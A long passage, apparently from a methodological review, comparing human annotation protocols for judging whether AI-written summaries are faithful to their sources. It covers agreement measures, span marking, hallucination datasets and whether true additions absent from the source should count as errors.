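The group with the highest kappa found the fewest unfaithful summaries. Comparing protocols properly requires precision, the share of rejected summaries that are unfaithful, and recall, the share of unfaithful summaries that the protocol rejects.

Suppose that six of ten summaries are unfaithful. Three hurried annotators each flag only the two with the most obvious errors and pass the other eight. They agree on every summary, so kappa is 1. Precision is 2/2, or 100%, but recall is 2/6, or 33%.

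Three slower annotators check the same ten summaries. All three notice the two obvious errors. Two annotators reject each of three other unfaithful summaries, and only one rejects the last. Two also wrongly reject the same faithful summary. The three are unanimous on only five of the ten summaries, and kappa is 0.33. But a majority vote rejects six summaries, five of them correctly, so precision and recall are both 5/6, or 83%. The other team has a higher kappa, so anyone choosing by kappa would pick that team even though it missed four of the six errors.

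Recall alone would be just as misleading, because a team that rejects every summary has a recall of 100%. Rejecting all 96 story summaries would give a precision of 63%, since 60 of them are unfaithful, compared with 77% for the hybrid method.

The kappas in the table above are also not directly comparable, because one is for sentences and the other two are for whole summaries. A sentence-level kappa reflects many easy decisions about correct sentences. Even with a kappa of 0.85, the freelancers often disagreed about errors. In 21 of the 35 summaries they rejected, there was no sentence that all three rejected. This was more common with the newer models (15 of 20 rejected summaries) than with the older ones (6 of 15), so people may be finding it harder to agree on errors as summaries become more fluent.

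### How suggestions change verdicts

GPT-4's suggestions helped people find errors that others had missed. The hybrid group rejected 36 summaries that the freelancers judging sentences had passed, and 21 of those summaries did contain an error.

The other 15 were false alarms. In one story, the narrator, Hope, says that a woman cursed her father "with me as the vessel". The summary described Hope as a victim of the curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error, and the freelancers agreed. But Hope also says that the woman cursed her to this life, so the summary was right.

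The prompt made such mistakes likely because it told GPT-4, "You must identify a possible inconsistency", even if the summary had none. The freelancers had to explain in writing why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion, but they still made these mistakes. Of the 15 false alarms, 14 were about summaries by the newer models, and the group rejected half of the faithful summaries in that set. One plausible reason is that every suggestion about a faithful summary is wrong, so an annotator has to disagree with all of them.

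Overall, the hybrid method rejected 83% of unfaithful summaries, but it also rejected 42% of faithful ones, which is a serious problem when most summaries are faithful. If only 10 of 100 summaries were unfaithful, the method would, at the same rates, correctly reject about 8 and wrongly reject about 38. It is therefore better suited to selecting summaries for a second review than to producing final labels, and Subbiah and colleagues recommend it only with such a review.

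An earlier OpenAI experiment had more encouraging results. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list flaws in short summaries, some of which contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. People who saw eight model-written critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. About the same share of criticisms were valid in both groups (71% with help, 73% without).

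But people with help also wrote more criticisms. The published figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. A reader can ignore an invalid criticism in a list, but under the minimum rule a single one is enough to fail a faithful summary. Many of the criticisms in this experiment were about missing content rather than faithfulness.

The kind of help people get matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people used the web to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. Different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

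| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. GPT-4's list in the story experiment resembles those added verdicts, because each item is a claim that something is wrong. Showing only the relevant passages might have caused fewer false alarms, although highlighted passages have also led people to accept wrong answers in other experiments.

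When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after their raters had more practice, evidence no longer improved accuracy, and a version with the AI's verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were with no help. A protocol that works in a short pilot may therefore need retesting later in a long annotation project.

Seeing a model's suggestions can also make annotators agree more without making them more accurate. In the study of conversation themes by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators chose the same labels 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the interface had already filled in a model's labels. So when people have seen the same suggestions, their agreement is weak evidence that they would have reached the same verdicts independently.

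### What the labels did to the scores of automatic checkers

Subbiah and colleagues tested automatic checkers against both the labels from the freelancers who judged sentences and the merged set of labels. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. It averages the share of unfaithful summaries that a checker rejects and the share of faithful summaries that it passes.

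The best checker used a method from *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024). One model splits the summary into claims, GPT-4 judges each claim against the story, and the summary passes only if every claim passes.

| Measure | Freelancers' labels | Merged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries caught by the checker | 24 of 35 | 35 of 60 |
| Faithful summaries among the 51 it passed | 40 | 26 |
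| Balanced accuracy of the checker | 67% | 65% |
| Balanced accuracy of the researchers | 69% | 86% |

The checker's balanced accuracy barely changed, but a summary that passed had a 78% chance of being faithful by the freelancers' labels and a 51% chance by the merged labels. Judged by the freelancers' labels alone, the checker appeared about as good as the researchers. The researchers scored higher on the merged labels, partly because their own verdicts went into that set, but the checker still missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

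Simpler checkers did worse on both sets. GPT-4, asked for one yes or no per summary, fell from 63% on one set to 58% on the other. Mixtral, an open model asked to reason before answering, judged 97% of the summaries faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers judged the same share faithful, so Mixtral would have looked like an excellent checker if they had supplied the reference labels.

Better labels can also raise models' scores. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several language models relabel 160 items from each of four older datasets. When the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing the verdict or the label. In the dataset of news summaries, the models disagreed with 39% of the labels, and the researchers concluded that 17% of all the labels were wrong. Error rates across the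 four datasets ranged from 6% to 21%, and correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

However, Nahum and colleagues reviewed only the labels on which people and models disagreed, so a label stayed wrong if a person and the models had missed the same error. Every correction also moved a label towards the models' joint verdict, so the measured accuracy of that verdict could only rise. Subbiah and colleagues looked for errors that people had missed, and their corrections made the best checker look slightly worse. To estimate how often labels are wrong in either direction, researchers would also need to recheck a random sample of the items on which people and models agree.

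### Readers who already know the book

It is practical for several groups to read short stories in full, but a novel takes many hours, and paying three groups to read one would be very expensive. Kim and colleagues got around this by hiring 14 people who had already read recently published books for pleasure. The 26 books averaged about 121,000 tokens.

Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader labelled each claim "faithful", "unfaithful", "partial support" or "can't verify", gave a reason and, where possible, quoted evidence from the book. Readers had a searchable copy of the book but weren't expected to reread it. Judging all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and paid $200.

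Readers who know the whole book can judge claims that can't be checked against a single passage. Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims and found that half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. Some readers said they knew at once whether a claim about a theme was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Readers who remember the book well can also recognise an invented event without searching 400 pages for it.

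A drawback of this design is that most claims have only one judge. Kim and colleagues found second readers for just two of the books. On the 115 claims that two people judged, the readers agreed on 105 (91.3%, with a kappa of 0.62). At the same rate, two readers would disagree on about 275 of the 3,158 claims, which is more than the 247 that readers labelled unfaithful. Two books are a small sample, but the estimate suggests that other readers could have labelled quite a different set of claims unfaithful.

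Kim and colleagues also compared each reader's verdicts on the first and last summaries of five books. They found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning, and the readers had given both claims in every pair the same label. This is good evidence that the readers weren't answering carelessly, but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because someone who misremembers a scene will probably misremember it both times.

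### Pairs of faithful and unfaithful summaries

*LongNovel*, a benchmark from August 2026, creates many of its errors on purpose. It covers Chinese novels and chapters of English books, in extracts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its test set has 600 summaries, half of them labelled as hallucinated.

Some of the hallucinated summaries come from models that were asked only to summarise the text. Two other models scored these from 0 to 5 for consistency, and a third made the final decision. A score of 0 to 2 counts as hallucinated, and 3 to 5 as clean. Language models made the other hallucinated summaries by inserting errors of eight kinds into faithful ones, such as a wrong number or a reversed order of events.

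Two researchers then checked 204 of the test summaries. They saw each hallucinated summary beside a clean one and compared both with the source. Their agreement on whether a summary was hallucinated was 0.902, and Cohen's kappa for the individual error types ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

These figures are far above the 0.27 that Subbiah and colleagues' researchers reached on much shorter texts, but the task here was easier. An annotator who sees one version in which Retief knocks out Lemuel and another in which Lemuel knocks out Retief knows exactly what to look up, while someone checking a single summary has no such clue. The pairing was also meant to filter out ambiguous cases, which people disagree about most.

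An error that appears in both versions is easy to overlook, because comparing them doesn't draw attention to it. This matters because many of the benchmark's clean examples come from human-written summaries that a language model had condensed. Under the cut-off, a summary with a score of 3 can also count as clean despite small mistakes. A high kappa on these pairs therefore doesn't show that the clean summaries are free of errors.

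Planting errors in summaries lets researchers measure recall for each kind of error without relying on annotators to find the errors first. GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the strongest models, identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. On the longest texts, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy was 74%, while the best single model tested, DeepSeek-v4-flash, reached 83%. These results may not carry over to the subtler mistakes that current models make when they summarise a novel without being asked to introduce errors.

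## Asking annotators to mark the wrong words themselves

In free span marking, annotators get the whole summary and highlight any words the source doesn't support. They have to find each error and decide where it begins and ends. When annotators judge clauses instead, someone else has already divided up the summary, and they answer yes or no about each clause.

Suppose a summary of the Ebola article contains the sentence "The FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." Three annotators who notice the mistake would all answer no if asked whether the sentence is faithful to the article. If they had to mark the wrong words instead, one might highlight "rejected", another "rejected the first Ebola vaccine" and the third the whole sentence. Unmarked words are also harder to interpret than a yes, because the annotator may have either checked or skipped them.

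### Hotel highlights

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) used two protocols to evaluate hotel "highlights", short summaries that a language model writes from hotel descriptions to help travellers choose.

The first set of labels came from an earlier study of 120 highlights. Thirty people judged each highlight, choosing "no errors", "hallucination", "contradiction" or both types of error. Schmidtová and colleagues removed everyone who missed a very obvious hallucination in a test item, which left 19 to 22 judgements per highlight. They scored each highlight by the share of people who reported a hallucination, rather than by majority vote.

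For the second set, 124 crowdworkers marked spans in 496 highlights, with two people per highlight. They assigned each span to one of three types:

- Not checkable: the description never mentions the information, for example that the hotel accepts pets.
- Misleading: the information is in the description, but the highlight changes its meaning, for example by calling an attraction 10 km away "close".
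- Incorrect: the highlight contradicts the description or contains a severe error, such as the wrong place.

In one example from the instructions, a highlight for a hotel in Istanbul puts Schiphol Airport 15 minutes away by car. The airport is incorrect because Schiphol is in Amsterdam. The driving time is a separate "not checkable" error because the description gives only distances.

The team ran three pilots to test the guidelines and see how much mental effort and time the task took, and then separated short descriptions from long ones. They encouraged workers to search the text with Ctrl+F and paid them £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour if they passed two attention checks. The total cost was almost £800, or about £1.60 per highlight.

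Only 24% of the span workers passed the checks, compared with roughly 70% in the first protocol. One check was a highlight that described a hotel in Dubai as having views of the Hudson River. The span workers had to pass two checks instead of one, but if they had passed each with a probability of 70%, about half would still have passed both.

Many workers marked too much. Experts at the travel company trivago reviewed 20 marks of each type and found no error in 32 of the 60. Workers overmarked long descriptions more, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that they marked information when they couldn't quickly find it in the text. The definitions may also have contributed, because "not checkable" included subjective information, such as quietness, although the researchers considered promotional phrases such as "a local gem" acceptable even without support.

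According to the marks, 58% of highlights had no errors. False marks lower that figure and missed errors raise it. The experts reviewed only marked text, so nobody knows how many errors the workers missed. Discarding the workers who failed the checks would have left too little data. If the workers who passed were spread at random, 58% of highlights would have lost both annotators and only 6% would have kept both.

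Schmidtová and colleagues compared the two sets of labels only indirectly, by testing how well automatic scores correlated with each. The table leaves out the minus signs on these correlations, which were negative because higher scores went with fewer errors.

| Automatic score | Correlation with share of people reporting a hallucination | Correlation with number of annotators marking any error |
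|---|---|---|
| Share of words also in the description | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Entailment, as judged by a small model | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The researchers attribute the lower correlations to the span labels having only three possible values (zero, one or two annotators). Averaging over fewer people adds noise, but by the standard formula, going from 20 annotators to two can shrink a correlation by a factor of 3.2 at most, and only if individual answers are almost pure noise. These correlations shrank by factors of 3.7 and 3.0, so the number of annotators is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers also removed unreliable people from the first set but not from the second, so the comparison can't show that marking spans is a worse method than choosing a category.

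### Measuring agreement on spans

Kappa and alpha measure how well annotators agree on a fixed list of items. There is no such list when annotators choose which words to mark, because one may mark a span that another never considered, as *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, points out. Researchers therefore either measure how much the marked spans overlap or treat every word as an item.

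Suppose that annotator A marks "rejected" (one word) and annotator B marks "rejected the first Ebola vaccine" (five words). Intersection over union (IoU) divides the words that both marked by the words that at least one marked:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 1/5 = 0.2

The F1 score, which James describes as a common choice for spans, treats one annotator's marks as predictions and the other's as the answer key. It comes out the same whichever way round they are:

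F1 = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

Other measures give very different results for the same two marks.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact match of spans | 0 |
| Any overlap between spans | 1 |
| IoU | 0.2 |
| F1 | 0.33 |
| Share of words with the same label, in this nine-word sentence | 0.56 |
| Share of words with the same label, in a 200-word summary with no other marks | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa over the words of the 200-word summary | 0.33 |

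Reporting the first two measures together helps separate disagreement about where an error starts and ends from disagreement about what counts as an error. *MisSpans* (2026), which covers false statements in fake news, reported both and found that annotators mostly agreed on the individual pieces of misinformation, though not on their exact spans.

For the hotel highlights, F1 between the two sets of human marks was 0.34 on long descriptions and 0.28 on short ones. When a match also required the same error type, F1 fell to 0.20 and 0.11. "Misleading" may be an especially difficult type, since *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) also used it and reports near-zero agreement.

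Agreement on spans can be higher. When Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark hallucinated words in news summaries, kappa over words was between 0.61 and 0.80.

When there are more than two annotators, "IoU" can refer to a different measure. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of AI-written answers in 14 languages that people checked against Wikipedia. To measure agreement, they add up the characters that each annotator marked, then divide by the number of annotators times the number of characters that anyone marked. They call this IoU, but if we count words instead of characters, it gives 0.6 for the two Ebola marks, while ordinary IoU gives 0.2. Two annotators whose marks didn't overlap at all would score 0.5.

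Agreement was 0.87 for Italian and 0.49 for English, where some answers had up to 12 annotators. The lowest possible agreement score falls as annotators are added, from 0.33 with three to 0.08 with 12. Vázquez and colleagues confirmed that using fewer annotators per answer raises the English score, though the number of annotators didn't account for all of the disagreement.

### The errors that RAGTruth's annotators left unmarked

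*RAGTruth*, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), is the largest human-marked dataset discussed here. It has nearly 18,000 texts by six now-dated models, including 5,658 news summaries. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. They marked each unsupported span and classified it as either contradicting the source or baseless, and as either evident or subtle. Two people annotated every text, with a third review if they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of texts and 78.8% of spans, although Niu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the second figure.

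These annotators were much better qualified than the hotel workers, but they still seem to have missed many errors. When other researchers re-annotated 408 of the summaries and answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, according to *RT4CHART*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Some of the increase could come from a stricter standard, or from splitting one long span into several short ones, but probably not all of it.

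Yu and colleagues then reviewed labels across the whole test set of 2,675 texts. A language model flagged 1,546 texts where its judgement differed from the original label, and two of the researchers checked those. This raised the number of hallucination cases by a factor of 1.68. They also checked 70 random texts where the model and the original label agreed, and found more than 98% of those labels correct. This makes it less likely that the annotators and the model both missed many of the same errors.

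### Six datasets, one label

Huang and Lane (2026) merged six human-marked datasets, including RAGTruth and the English part of Mu-SHROOM, into a benchmark called *SHAM-Bench*. It has 6,461 texts, more than half of them summaries, and every word is labelled as hallucinated or not.

This discards RAGTruth's error types and the grades in *FaithBench* (2024), whose annotators labelled spans "questionable", "benign" or "unwanted". A harmless addition can therefore count the same as a reversed finding.

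The single label also hides differences in how much text the annotators marked. Mu-SHROOM told annotators to mark the "minimum number of characters" that someone would have to edit or delete to correct the answer. RAGTruth's annotators often marked more. One source passage recommends weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy for the best ultrasound pictures, but a model wrote 20 to 32. The annotators marked these 11 words: "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Under Mu-SHROOM's rule, they would have marked only the two numbers. A program that did the same would locate the error exactly, but its F1 against the RAGTruth label would be 0.31.

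The share of words marked as hallucinated varies enormously, even among summaries.

| Source of the summaries | Average share of words marked | Span F1 of a detector trained on RAGTruth | Sentence F1 of the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 3% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| *FaithBench* | 15% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Older summaries, adapted from Maynez and colleagues | 47% | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The older models probably made more errors, so marking rules can't explain the whole range. Scoring the detector on whole sentences, which ignores exactly where a marked error starts and ends, removes some of the gap between datasets for the older summaries but almost none for *FaithBench*. The detector and *FaithBench*'s annotators must therefore often disagree about which sentences contain an error.

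GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 75% of the human-marked spans. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors, such as marks on text that the source supports. That would be about 16% of all the human marks. Nobody verified these classifications, but the experts who reviewed the hotel highlights also found many false marks. Huang and Lane argue that such problems are unlikely to change the ranking of detectors, but this is doubtful because RAGTruth provides about 41% of the benchmark and its original labels favour detectors trained to mark little text.

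### When span marks are worth the cost

An editor who sees a no on a whole summary knows that something is wrong, but not what to change. A no on a clause narrows the search, and a marked span can show the exact word or number. Other people can also review a mark when they know its location. The trivago experts rejected 32 of the 60 marks and estimated the business risk of the remaining 28 errors. They considered only two of these likely to lead to compensation claims or serious damage to the company's reputation. Error types help developers too, since a model that invents amenities needs a different fix from one that confuses distances.

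Marking a span doesn't supply the correct wording, so if the text needs correcting, annotators might as well rewrite it. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people correct the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM and treated deleted words as errors. The rewriters identified more erroneous text than the original annotators, and their agreement was 0.76, compared with 0.46 for the span marks.

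The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia. The 0.46 is also suspiciously low for a measure that counts agreement on unmarked text, since people who marked each word by tossing a coin would agree about half the time. Rewriters may delete correct words to make a sentence read well, so a deletion is not always an error.

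Spans are most useful if someone will repair the summaries, or if the labels will be used to train or test a program that has to locate errors. They add less if the aim is to choose between summaries. Niu and colleagues trained a detector on their spans and used it to choose between the outputs of two small models. Picking a text with no detected errors reduced the hallucination rate from 52% to 19%, though only 328 of 450 cases had such a text. But a detector that gave one yes or no per text could have been used the same way.

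The exact boundaries of marked spans also matter little for ranking models. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation* reports high agreement on the models' overall error counts despite fuzzy boundaries. Language models can mark spans far more cheaply than people, but *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' marks agree only moderately with those of skilled annotators.

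A quicker compromise is to ask annotators for a yes or no on every clause, and for the exact wrong words only after a no. They then can't skip a clause unnoticed, and they spend no time choosing word boundaries in clauses they accept.

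## Statements that are true but absent from the source

Whichever protocol they follow, annotators will come across true statements that the source doesn't contain. Krishna and colleagues gave an example to the people who rated whole summaries. The source passage lists foods that contain vitamin C, including citrus fruits, guava, broccoli and potatoes, but it doesn't mention apples. One summary includes the statement "Apple contains vitamin C". Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that this is "a globally correct fact", but they told raters to treat it as incorrect because it isn't in the source. They told raters to treat "Chicken contains vitamin C" as incorrect too.

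Under this strict rule, annotators compare a statement only with the source, and its truth makes no difference. Krishna and colleagues call unsupported statements "factual errors", which makes the rule easy to misunderstand. A rater who took the term in its everyday sense would accept the statement about apples.

### How often additions are true

The strict rule would rarely penalise a true statement if nearly all additions were false. Maynez and colleagues tested whether they were, using one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries by models and one by the article's journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary and classified them as distorting the source or adding to it. In a second round, three annotators judged whether the 1,869 model-written summaries with unsupported words were true. They could use the article, Wikipedia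 and Google Search.

| Summaries by | Contain an addition | Contain an addition and are entirely true | Entirely true, as a share of those with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 63.3% | 2.2% | 3% |
| TConvS2S | 71.5% | 5.0% | 7% |
| TranS2S | 68.1% | 3.4% | 5% |
| BertS2S | 64.1% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Journalists | 73.1% | Not checked | Not checked |

About 94% of the model-written summaries with an addition failed the truth check. But a summary passed only if all three annotators considered the whole sentence true, so a true addition didn't count if the sentence also contained a mistake. For example, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a politician who doesn't exist.

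For *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), two of the researchers and three graduate students labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries of BBC articles by the model BART. They first checked whether the article entailed each item. If it didn't, they looked for evidence elsewhere, often on Wikipedia or Google, and labelled the item non-factual if they found nothing to confirm or refute it. The articles supported 1,921 items, and another 55 distorted something in the articles. The remaining 862 were additions, of which 441 (51%) were true.

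The gap between 6% and 51% comes partly from judging whole sentences in one study and single items in the other. Maynez and colleagues also counted invented events, which are probably false more often than added names or job titles. Their models were also weaker than BART. Models that know more should add true statements more often, so neither figure is a good guide to current summarisers.

### The "according to" test

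Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the strict rule into a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). For summaries, it has two steps:

1. The annotator reads the summary without the article and decides whether all of it is understandable. A summary that gives "the magnitude" without mentioning which earthquake it means fails here.
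2. If the summary passes, the annotator sees the article and decides whether it supports all the information in the summary. They do this by putting "according to the news article" in front of the summary and asking whether the result is accurate.

The first step keeps annotators from using the article to fill gaps in the summary. Rashkin and colleagues found that annotators were otherwise too forgiving of unclear text.

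Their formal definition calls a sentence s, read at a time t, attributable to a set of source passages P if "a generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The time matters because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true only after a certain date. If a sentence depends on what came before it, the hearer judges a paraphrase that makes sense on its own. For example, "He was 25 years old" might become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

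The apple statement fails the test. Apples do contain vitamin C, but the sentence "According to the passage, apples contain vitamin C" is false.

The generic hearer is an imaginary ordinary reader, and the definition doesn't specify what this reader knows. In practice, nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad made the judgements, with five judging each item. Rashkin and colleagues told them to apply the test strictly, assuming nothing beyond the text, but they acknowledge that cultural background and expertise affect the answers.

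On news summaries, the annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.69 for whether the article supported the summary and 0.46 for whether the summary was understandable. Two of the researchers also judged 50 summaries and discussed them until they agreed. The alpha between the annotators' judgements and these verdicts was 0.61 for support but −0.04 for understandability, which is no better than chance. Many of the summaries were vague news highlights, and the researchers judged these more strictly. People with different backgrounds apparently applied the "according to" test similarly, but they didn't share a standard for what an ordinary reader understands.

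### Reasons to check only against the source

Under the strict rule, annotators don't have to check facts outside the source. Cao and colleagues' annotators often had to search the web for a single name or date, and their label for an addition could depend on what they found. For a private document, such as meeting minutes, a search may find nothing. Whether a statement is true can also change over time. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a summary calls Jean-Claude Juncker the President of the European Commission. That was true when the article appeared, but he had left office by the time they published their study, so an annotator had to judge the statement as of the right date.

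Asking annotators to research whether a summary is true doesn't necessarily make their labels less consistent. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, agreement on whether a summary was true had a kappa between 0.88 and 0.91, well above the agreement on which words were unsupported. The comparison isn't quite fair, because judging a whole sentence is easier than sorting its words into categories, but it suggests that the main drawback of checking truth is the time it takes.

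The rule also protects people who rely on a summary, because they can check everything in it against the document. If half of the additions are false, as with BART, readers can't tell which half without looking outside the document. Even a true addition can lead a reader to a false conclusion about the document. Suppose a summary of a witness statement includes the detail that it was raining. Weather records confirm the rain, but the witness never mentioned it. A lawyer who relied on the summary would be wrong about what the witness said, which could matter more than whether it rained.

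How serious it is to add a true statement that the source lacks depends on how people read the summary. Few readers would assume that the article itself gave Juncker's title. A summary could also separate added background from reported content, for example with brackets, though Krishna and colleagues' strict rule makes no exception for that.

### Reasons to allow true additions

Cao and colleagues' main example of a useful addition is a summary that gives Juncker's title when the article calls him only "Mr Juncker". The title helps readers who don't follow European politics. Maynez and colleagues also favour allowing additions that are true and improve the summary, because people naturally use background knowledge when they summarise. They mention sports reports, where knowledge of the game adds context.

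The strict rule would mean that journalists are poor summarisers, since 77% of their summaries in the BBC data contained at least one unsupported word. Rashkin and colleagues got a similar result when they applied their test to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| Summaries by | Method | Supported, as a share of understandable summaries |
|---|---|---|
| MatchSum | Copies sentences from the article | 99.4% |
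| Pointer-Generator | Copies and rewrites | 97.8% |
| BigBird | Rewrites | 87.2% |
| Journalists | Write highlights for readers | 54.1% |

One of the journalists' highlights says that the football club Blackpool is at the bottom of its league, but the article doesn't mention this. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the journalist expected sports readers to know the standings already.

A defender of the rule can reply that these texts were never meant to summarize the article alone. The BBC sentences introduce their articles, and the CNN and Daily Mail highlights sometimes refer to a headline or picture that the dataset leaves out. The low scores are then a reason not to use such texts as examples of good summaries, rather than evidence that the rule is wrong. The top score for a program that copies sentences is also acceptable if the test measures only support, but it becomes a problem if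 developers treat the score as a measure of overall quality.

The choice of rule also affects what models learn. A model that loses reward for every unsupported word would learn to leave out Juncker's title. Cao and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise false additions, and penalised only those when training a summariser. The classifier was 91% accurate at judging whether a name, date or number was factual, so it would still sometimes penalise a true detail or reward a false one.

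### Plain-language medical summaries

Additions are hardest to avoid when a summary explains its source to people who lack the background to read it. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examines 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, each written by the person who wrote the accompanying scientific abstract. Four annotators with biomedical degrees and fact-checking experience classified each of the 2,740 sentences as either simplifying the abstract or adding an explanation. Two people judged each summary, and a third settled disagreements.

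You and Guo classified 1,213 sentences (44%) as explanations. About 66% of these, roughly 800 sentences or four per summary, could not be checked against the abstract. They make up 29% of all the sentences and would fail under the strict rule, although You and Guo assume they are true because the person who did the research wrote them.

The explanations were not mainly definitions, however.

| Function of the sentence | Explanations | Simplifications |
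|---|---|---|
| Background | 533 | 329 |
| Definition | 82 | 44 |
| Example | 10 | 3 |
| Method or result | 512 | 1,107 |
| Other | 76 | 44 |

Background, definitions and examples make up just over half of the explanations, and it would be odd to fail a summary for defining a term such as "bronchodilator". But 42% of the explanations concern methods or results, and if a model wrote one of these, a reader would want to know where it came from. Authors can take such details from the full review, so some of these explanations might pass if annotators checked the summary against the review instead of its abstract.

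Annotators also did not agree reliably on whether a sentence simplified the abstract or explained something new. Kappa was 0.43, the lowest of the three agreement scores in the study. A rule that exempted explanations from source checking would depend on this distinction.

Another option is to check summaries against reference works as well as the source. You and Guo's automatic checker compares simplifications with the abstract, and explanations with the abstract, medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. They measured how often a checker scores a true summary above a false one; guessing would give 50%. For summaries containing only explanations, the result was 73% with the abstract alone and 81% with all three sources. A reader could still trace the added statements to a reference, but someone would have to decide which references are authoritative.

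You and Guo had GPT-4o create their false summaries by altering true ones. Their checker did much worse on FareBio, a dataset in which seven language models each summarised 25 scientific articles. It scored 66%, below six of the seven other checkers they tested. In FareBio, any sentence that annotators could trace to the source counts as correct, so all the false sentences are additions. This favours checkers that reject whatever the source lacks. Agreement on the labels was also modest, with a kappa of 0.48 on a sample of 34 sentences.

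FareBio, which labels true additions separately, gives a more recent picture of what models add. Of its 175 summaries, 53 contain at least one true addition and 33 contain at least one false sentence. Models writing for a general audience evidently add a good deal of correct information, but false additions are common enough that accepting every addition unchecked would be unsafe.

### Knowledge needed to read a sentence

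Even under the strict rule, annotators need some knowledge from outside the source. Suppose a source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a summary states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this among their difficult cases because such knowledge varies from person to person.

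It helps to ask whether a statement could be established without the source. The statement about running time depends on the source, because knowing which films belong to the trilogy doesn't tell a reader how long they are. General knowledge is enough to establish the statement about apples, so an annotator could consistently accept the running time and reject the apples. By the same reasoning, Juncker's title is an addition, because nothing in the article helps establish it.

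Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States but never connects the two. If a journalist's summary calls him "President Obama", they count it as a distortion of the source, though many readers wouldn't notice that anything had been added.

Annotators can also disagree when an answer gives a fuller name than the source does. In one item from Rashkin and colleagues' study of question answering, the answer named Ann Veneman as the winner of an award, while the source passage called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators decided that the passage didn't support the answer.

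Their instructions for news summaries include an example about a rugby match between Saracens and Clermont. The summary names the stadium and refers to "the sarries pack", but neither appears in the article, so the verdict is "not fully attributable". The explanation says the nickname refers to "the opposing team". Whoever wrote it apparently didn't know that Sarries is Saracens' own nickname, which an English rugby fan would take for granted.

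### Dates worked out from context

Readers can sometimes work out a date or an age that the source doesn't state. Rashkin and colleagues' passage about George Harrison gives his birthday as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. His birthday had already passed by November, so he was 25 when the album came out. They consider the statement that he was 25 attributable, even though the passage never gives his age at the time.

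In another example, they reject a date that is more precise than the source gives. A passage states that the New York subway opened in 1904, and an answer says it opened in "late 1904". The subway did open in October of that year, but nothing in the passage indicates when in the year it opened.

The 2016 London election lies between the two. The article, published in 2015, reports that the current mayor "will step down next year", so readers need the publication date to work out the year of the election. Maynez and colleagues treat "2016" as an addition. Whether this is right depends on whether the publication date belongs to the source document, and annotators need a rule to decide that. Annotators who reject "2016" would still accept a summary that copied "next year", although it would mislead anyone who read it a few years later.

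### Summaries that correct the source

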